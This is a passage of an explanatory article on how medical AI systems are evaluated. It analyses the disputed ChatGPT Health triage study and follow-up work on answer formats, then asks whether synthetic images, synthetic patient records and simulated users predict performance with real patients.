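The asthma failure is still well documented. ChatGPT Health's explanations described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it because the patient could speak in full sentences. ChatGPT Health made the same mistake in 28 of 32 answers, so the error is very unlikely to be random.

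### What an odds ratio of 11.7 means

Ramaswamy's team used the 30 vignettes with two acceptable triage levels to test whether other people's remarks changed the advice. The advice differed from the baseline answer in 8 of 240 answers without a remark and in 32 of 240 with one. The odds of a change (changed answers divided by unchanged ones) therefore rose by a factor of 4.5, from 8/232 to 32/208.

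The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). It is higher because the statistical model allows the advice to change more readily for some vignettes than for others, and the ratio describes the effect within a single vignette. If the advice for a vignette would change 10% of the time without a remark, adding one raises the odds from 1:9 to 11.7:9, a probability of 57%. If it would change only 1% of the time, the probability rises to 11%. Across all the vignettes, changes were four times as common with a remark, not 12 times.

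The article's abstract describes the remarks as playing down the symptoms and reports that most changes were towards less urgent care. The evidence for a direction is weak, because 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more, and the odds ratio counts both. According to the methods section, some remarks were false alarms instead of false reassurance. The experiment therefore shows that remarks can change the advice, but not that reassurance makes it less urgent. To show that, the team would have to report the results for reassuring and alarming remarks separately.

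Most of the changes were harmless by the study's own standard, since 30 of the 32 answers that changed after a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The added length of the prompt probably doesn't explain the changes, because mentioning obstacles to care also lengthened it but raised the number of changed answers only from 17 to 23 out of 240.

### No significant difference by race or sex

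In cases that had one correct urgency level and needed a doctor within 48 hours, the advice was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are consistent with being Black roughly halving the odds of such an answer or raising them more than sevenfold. The rate of such answers could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to 14 points higher. The counts for women and men were also 19 and 16.

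This comparison again depends on two patients, because asthma and ketoacidosis account for 33 of the 35 answers that were not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health was wrong about asthma so often that a racial difference would have been hard to detect. For ketoacidosis with measurements, it was wrong in 4 of 8 versions with a Black patient and 1 of 8 with a white patient. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 28% of the time, so it isn't good evidence of bias, but it doesn't rule bias out.

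The prompts stated the patient's race only if the patient was Black, so part of any difference could come from mentioning race at all. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged in their reply to the reviewers that the wide interval did not demonstrate equity. In the article, they still credit ChatGPT Health with "resistance to sociodemographic biases" that earlier studies had found in other models, a stronger claim than these data support.

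### A crisis banner that came and went

Some of the vignettes described suicidal thoughts, for which ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line. In one scenario, about a 27-year-old, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal ones, although normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a crisis line. In another scenario, it appeared in all 16 versions with test results and in 7 of the 16 without. Across seven scenarios, it appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes.

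The team also concluded that the banner appeared less reliably in more serious cases. According to the supplement, it appeared in 16 of 96 answers when a patient with active suicidal thoughts had identified a method and in 23 of 96 when the patient had not. The data show that the banner was unpredictable, but each total comes from a single scenario, which is not enough to show that the banner became less likely as the risk rose.

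### Letters or free answers

Ramaswamy's team told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. A reviewer had suggested letting it answer freely, but the team kept the letters because they are easy to score consistently, and listed the restriction as a limitation.

In March 2026, researchers in Australia published a reply arguing that the evaluation format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. They have since revised the reply substantially, and the current version is Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

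Their first study used 17 scenarios that language models wrote under a doctor's direction. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose the correct level in 63.6% of answers under the original restrictions. They were correct in 70.1% when they received the messages without those restrictions and answered freely. Two of the five, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free answers into letters.

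The researchers also ran one asthma case 25 times in each answer format, with everything else unchanged. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | One letter | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

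This proves that the format can decide the result, but one case can't show how often that happens. The 17 scenarios were also a poor substitute for the originals. The models always recognised ketoacidosis, but the patient in the new scenario had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, while the original patient had only early symptoms. In the comparison across all 17 scenarios, the researchers removed both the letters and the general instructions to the model, so either change could have caused the improvement.

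### The same test on the original vignettes

For their second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the 60 original vignettes in the version where the patient is a white man, with no remark and no obstacle to care. They tested six models with two wordings and two forms of answer. An independent doctor checked that the patient-style wording kept the facts and the urgency of the original.

| Wording and form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Not urgent enough, four emergency vignettes |
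|---|---|---|
| Original, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free-form answers now scored worse than letter answers, reversing the earlier effect. Fraile Navarro's team say their earlier claim that natural conversation restores triage accuracy does not hold in general.

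Every free-text answer that under-triaged an emergency was scored as "within 24–48 hours". When the ketoacidosis case gave only symptoms, the models typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a ketone test was high or the patient couldn't do one. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the two models that scored the answers often chose the next less urgent level. A patient who followed the whole answer would probably reach the hospital in time, but one who acted only on the advice to be seen that day might not.

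The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored, because they collected a new answer for each format. A tester could separate them by having a model write its advice and then choose a letter in the same conversation.

They also question whether asthma belonged among the emergencies. Their doctor did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy's three physicians, who worked from published guidelines, disagreed. If a visit within 24–48 hours were also acceptable for the asthma patient, only 5 of the original 64 answers would have been wrong.

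But the format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's result. With the original prompt and a lettered answer, the six models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 versions, and not in the version that the six models received. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model, and the product adds its own instructions, so either could be responsible. The difference is smaller across all four emergency vignettes. In the versions that the six models received, ChatGPT Health got one of four wrong, and the six models got 8 of 48 answers wrong.

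Fraile Navarro's team also found that other people's remarks affected Claude Opus 4.6. Given only the symptoms of the patient with ketoacidosis, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all eight versions without a remark but in one of the eight with a remark. GPT-5.2 did so in all 16. Remarks can therefore sway some models even when the physicians accepted only one answer. Ramaswamy's team did not find this for ChatGPT Health.

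### Where the format has its effect

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, studied three small open models on the same 60 vignettes. With patient-style wording, choosing a letter lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in one model and raised it by 10 and 7 in the others, though the 7-point gain could be chance. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. The classifier was almost perfect when it used activity from the patient description, with an AUC of at least 0.95 in both formats. It did worse when it used activity from just before the model chose a letter.

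This suggests that the format affects the choice of answer more than it affects the processing of the case. However, the AUC may be too high because the researchers held out one vignette at a time, which would leave the other vignette about the same patient in the training data.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) tested a different format change, limiting four small models to two to three sentences of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.4% for Mistral 7B but fell from 50.0% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-R1 7B. A ranking of models based on one format may therefore not hold in another.

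### OpenAI's response and later tests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT Health performs in real situations. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. In Fraile Navarro's second study, 37% of the free answers contained a direct question to the patient, which gives this some support. But nobody answered those questions, so the study can't show whether a conversation would have led to better advice. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the original study, told Healthcare Brew that safety tests should show where such tools fail so that developers can add safeguards.

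Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), a team that included two of Nadkarni's co-authors, later ran the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a system for doctors that looks up medical sources. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, they found that its advice was not urgent enough in 12.5% of emergency answers. The rate was 25% when the answers were based on symptoms alone and zero when measurements were included. This is further evidence that a lettered answer doesn't by itself make a system miss half of these emergencies, though the study included no new illnesses. Remarks from other people had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.08). OpenEvidence also declined to choose a level in 65 answers, all about less urgent patients with no measurements.

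*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of emergencies. It tested 15 models on 112 psychiatric vignettes written by GPT-5.4, 28 of them emergencies. The models' advice was not urgent enough in 23 of 415 emergency answers (5.5%). The 95% confidence interval, which allows for related vignettes and repeated use of the same models, is 1.8% to 15.9%. Treating all 415 answers as independent would have given an interval of about 4% to 8%, which is too narrow.

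Free answers made little difference in this study. The models sent 96.2% of the emergencies for immediate care when they answered in a sentence and 94.5% when they chose a letter, possibly because the prompt for free answers specifically asked when the patient should be seen, which left less room for advice that was hard to place on the scale. Of the models' 786 errors, 763 were overly cautious. Psychiatric emergencies may be easier or harder to triage than asthma, so the 5.5% of emergencies not sent for immediate care with letter answers can't be compared directly with the original 52%.

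A later study of breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, is closer to the disputed asthma case. The advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

None of these studies tested ChatGPT Health on the four disputed emergency vignettes while allowing it to answer freely or ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product because it was not available where they work.

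## Whether constructed tests predict performance with real patients

Both sides in the dispute over ChatGPT Health relied on written vignettes, and even perfect vignettes wouldn't show what happens when ill people use the product. Constructed tests support some conclusions about real patients better than others.

### Rankings, weak spots and error rates

A hospital choosing between products needs to know how they rank. A developer deciding what to fix needs to know where performance falls, for instance with small tumours or blurred images. Anyone deciding whether a system is safe enough to use needs to know its error rate in the clinic.

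Suppose three systems correctly diagnose 90%, 80% and 70% of constructed cases, and 75%, 65% and 55% of real patients. The constructed test ranks the systems correctly, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but the test understates every system's error rate by 15 percentage points. To show that a constructed test ranks systems correctly, researchers have to run many systems on both kinds of case, because three systems would fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

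Researchers can check whether a constructed test has found a real weak spot using only one system, but they need real cases from both groups being compared. If a system misses more small tumours than large ones in simulated mammograms, they can check whether it does the same in real mammograms with tumours of known size. The direction of the difference matters more for this check than its exact magnitude. In the VICTRE simulation, the direction matched the human trial for masses but was the opposite for microcalcifications.

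Estimating an error rate for real patients takes the most evidence. A constructed test gives the right figure if its cases match the clinic's in mix and difficulty. Testers can correct the mix with hospital statistics, but they need real cases of every kind to check the difficulty, and a team with enough of those could usually measure the error rate directly.

### Damaged photographs and new photographs

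Most of the evidence on whether performance under artificial changes predicts performance under natural ones comes from everyday photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise or adversarial changes. Others used unaltered photographs from a different source, such as ImageNetV2, which researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind the standard ImageNet test set.

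Taori's team wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new photographs, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it has lost far more. The researchers therefore fitted a curve β to ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test, and measured how far each model lay above it:

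effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on the standard test)

They also calculated effective robustness for the artificial changes. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to damaged images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial changes the correlation was −0.05. A model that coped unusually well with noise and blur was therefore hardly more likely to cope unusually well with new photographs. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly for the ordinary models, so a buyer could have ranked those without testing them on damaged images.

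These classifiers are now old, and the result may partly reflect which kinds of damage researchers used at the time. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a better selection of damage. They measured how much training on one of 40 kinds helped a model resist another, then grouped the kinds that helped each other. This gave six groups, including blurs, colour distortions and changes of position. They then drew thousands of random selections of damage and tested how closely the accuracy 21 models lost on each selection matched their losses on five collections of natural images.

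More varied selections of damage correlated better with the natural collections. The average correlation was 0.668 for six kinds of damage from two groups and 0.716 for six kinds from all six groups. It rose to 0.748 with three kinds from every group, compared with 0.702 for the standard set of 15. A test with five kinds of noise and one kind of blur therefore probably predicts natural performance less well than a test with six more varied changes. ImageNetV2 was an exception that the researchers could not explain. The standard set predicted losses on it better than their own selections did, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785.

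That 0.857 looks incompatible with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found in a very similar comparison. The teams used different models, but the difference in measure probably matters more. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop that a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. A claim that artificial damage predicts real performance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

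Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied programs that label every pixel of a street scene, for instance as road or car. They compared the programs' performance on artificially damaged photographs with their performance on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
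|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A realistic-looking change isn't necessarily a good predictor. The artificial snow didn't look like real snow, but it gave the highest correlation. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did.

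The correlation of 0.759 reported by Agnihotri's team supports a rough ranking of programs, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a program loses in real fog. A tester who used the brightness test to choose a program for night driving could easily have picked the wrong one. The team also correlated raw scores, so some of the agreement may only mean that better programs do better on everything. Their conclusion that researchers don't need to go out and photograph bad conditions therefore goes too far.

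### Comparisons in medicine

Few medical studies have tested the same systems on both constructed cases and patients from other hospitals, and the closest ones are small or address a slightly different question.

*SURE-VQA* (2024) tested LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images. The model lost more of its performance when the type of scan or question changed than when the researchers added medium-strength blur, noise and brightness changes. Testing only with the artificial damage would have overestimated how well the model handles change. But stronger blur could have reversed the result, and a new type of scan is a bigger change than most systems face when they move to another hospital.

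*Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* compares constructed and real cases more directly, though its models checked radiology reports for confusion of left and right and did not diagnose patients. The researchers constructed faulty reports by swapping one "left" or "right" in each. Of the 120 reports with real errors, 117 also contained exactly one, yet every model found a smaller share of the real errors than of the constructed ones. A random swap often contradicts another part of the report, which probably makes it easier to find, whereas a real mistake may come from copied text where the side was never updated. Testing only on the constructed reports would have overestimated how well the models find real errors.

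A small study of breast cancer detection, *Hybrid Metaheuristic Feature Selection for Breast Cancer Detection in Digital Mammography*, found a much larger gap. Its method had an average AUC of 0.998 on synthetic data and about 0.50, no better than chance, on real mammograms from another collection. The synthetic test was meant to check that the method for choosing image features did not break down, so it was a poor guide to performance on new patients. There were also only 25 real cases. Even if half of them had cancer, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC would run from roughly 0.27 to 0.73, which is wide but still well below 0.998.

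The evidence is mixed on whether constructed tests rank models in the same order as real cases do. Liu's team found that models ranked in much the same order on artificially damaged scans as on scans with real damage, but MedScope-4B's lead on edited images disappeared on unedited colonoscopy frames. MedScope-4B had trained on the kinds of edit used in the test, and a ranking is more trustworthy if no system in it had that advantage.

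Like constructed tests, other tests can fail to predict performance elsewhere. According to *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*, one review of AI in radiology found that 81% of published tests on outside data showed a decline, and about a quarter showed a drop of 0.10 or more. The most useful constructed test would predict which systems will decline. To find out whether any test can do this, researchers would have to run dozens of systems on the same constructed cases and then at several outside hospitals.

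Until somebody does so, the advice in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* is reasonable. The paper recommends artificial damage as an intermediate step for teams that cannot get data from other hospitals. It describes this as better than testing at one site alone, but not a replacement for testing at several.

### Generating patients for small groups

A hospital may have real test cases but too few from a particular group, such as older patients from an ethnic minority. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose to fill the gap with synthetic records. Their method, 3S testing, works on tables of patient data:

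1. Train a generator on the real test set.
2. Have it produce a large number of records for the small group.
3. Run the prediction model on those records and calculate its accuracy.

The generator has no information beyond the test set, but it can still help because it learns from all the patients how the features relate to the outcome and applies this to the small group. If age and blood pressure affect the risk of death in much the same way in every group, data from the larger groups can make the estimate for the small one less noisy.

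The gain depends on how much noise the generator removes and how much error it adds. Suppose a model is right for 80% of a group. If the test set contains 25 patients from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Suppose the generator's estimate is 5 points too high on average and varies by 3 points from one test set to another. Its typical error is √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8 points, so it's the better estimate. With 200 real patients, the standard error of the real estimate falls to 2.8 points, and the hospital should ignore the generator's estimate unless the generator has improved. The two estimates have the same typical error at about 47 patients.

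van Breugel and colleagues tested the method on five medical and financial datasets and used accuracy on a much larger real sample as the truth. For small groups, the synthetic records usually gave a closer estimate than the ordinary test set. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 points with synthetic records and 20.3 with real ones.

The second of those figures is hard to explain. The researchers say they left out groups with fewer than 100 cases, and the standard error of an accuracy measured on 100 cases is at most 5 points. Chance therefore can't produce an average error of 20 points, so something else in the comparison must have made the real data look worse than they were.

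The method can also estimate performance in a different population. The tester specifies how some features are distributed there, and the generator fills in the rest of each record:

new population = new distribution of the known features × original distribution of the other features, given the known ones

In a prostate cancer study, researchers trained prediction models and a synthetic data generator on American patients, then used a few features from British patients to estimate how accurately the models would predict death in Britain. These estimates were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 points for estimates from the American test set. They also ranked the models correctly.

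This is the most encouraging result for estimating an error rate, but it doesn't give the error rate in a British clinic. The researchers had selected patients so that half of those in each country's data had died, whereas 6% died in the full American data. The study therefore didn't test the method on countries with different death rates, and such a difference could change a model's accuracy considerably.

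### When the generator's errors spoil the estimate

The average error can be small even when the estimate for one model is far off. In a similar test, van Breugel's team used data from COVID-19 patients in the south of Brazil to estimate the accuracy of prediction models in the north. The average error was 4.5 points, but the error for one model, a neural network, was 17.8 points. A rival method that used unlabelled records from northern patients was off by 3.3 points for that network.

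How well synthetic data predicts real performance also depends on the generator. The researchers compared three generators on income data, using each to estimate a model's accuracy for each racial group. The best generator's estimates were off by 3 points or less for four of the five groups. The other two were off by 16 to 38 points for every group, even though one of them scored only slightly worse than the best on the usual statistical measures of realism, so a good realism score doesn't guarantee good estimates.

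Even the best generator's estimate was off by 17.6 points for the second-largest group, which made up 9% of the data. That group had roughly 190 of the about 2,100 people in the real test set. If the model was right for 85% of them, an estimate from the real data alone would have had a standard error of about 2.6 points, so using the synthetic records instead would have made the estimate much worse. The researchers had not tuned the generators individually for this comparison, and doing so might have reduced the error.

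As a safeguard, a tester using this method can train several generators from different random starting points and report how far their estimates differ. In groups with fewer than ten real patients, the resulting intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, which would indicate that more data is needed. But the generators can agree and still all be wrong. Suppose a disease causes different symptoms in a small group, and the test set contains only eight patients from it. All the generators may give synthetic patients in that group the majority's symptoms. A diagnostic system that recognises only those symptoms would then appear to work well in the small group, even though it fails on real patients there.

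### When members of the public use the model

Testing the model alone also leaves out the person who uses it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the user's effect in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

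The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned each person to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
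|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models. In all three groups with a chatbot, fewer than 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which works out to a little under half of its answers. Chatbot users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of answers, about the same as the control group.

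The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from about 95% when they had the whole scenario, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read, the first message gave only some of the necessary information. A larger drop came afterwards, when participants didn't list a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

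Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

The models also ranked differently when people used them. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions on its own, Command R+ named a relevant one most often in conversation, and people who used GPT-4o listed the most relevant conditions in the end. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

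Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions for a scenario correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that scenario gave the right answer.

Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real participants would do. When a language model played the patient in 300 conversations, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

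For each model, the researchers fitted a line predicting people's accuracy in a scenario from the simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated users scored 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, people would also score 10 points higher on average. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. They are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they don't support using these simulated patients to find the scenarios in which people will have trouble.

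The participants weren't ill, so they had less reason to read the advice carefully and no symptoms of their own to notice. The study also ran in 2024, and all three models are now well behind the best ones. A newer model might reduce both losses by asking better questions and making its main suggestion clearer. Researchers would have to test this in conversations with people, because higher scores on complete vignettes can't show it.

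### When physicians receive planted errors

Another trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors would reject errors planted in an AI's advice. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training.

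Both groups could use the same chatbot, so the trial isolates the effect of the errors. It can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because no group worked without AI. The average effect includes physicians who never consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read its suggestions was probably larger.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, describes the goal as matching physicians' scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. Researchers therefore have to measure both how often physicians accept wrong suggestions and how often they reject right ones, as in the tests of models that receive a clinician's opinion.

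These two rates determine how a model's errors affect patients. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and the doctor accepts 60% of its wrong diagnoses and corrects the rest, but also replaces 5% of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Together they are wrong in 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5% of cases, slightly more than the model alone. If the developer halves the model's error rate, the combined rate falls by only about a quarter, to 7.75%. The benefit would be smaller if the doctor trusted the better model more and accepted a larger share of its remaining errors.

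### Synthetic data as evidence for regulators

In their 2024 review of synthetic data in radiology, Sizikova and colleagues at the FDA set stricter requirements for synthetic data in testing than in training, because test cases have to represent the patients for whom the device is intended. The more an application relies on synthetic data, the more evidence the company needs that the data support its claims. The evidence required also depends on the exact role of the data (the "context of use"), how much they influence the regulator's decision, and what a wrong decision would mean for patients. In the review's example of a diagnostic device trained partly on synthetic images, the main evidence of safety and effectiveness would still come from a robust test set of real patients. The review also lists unsolved problems, including how to combine synthetic cases with a small set of real ones,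 which 3S testing attempts to do. As a research paper, the review does not set FDA policy.
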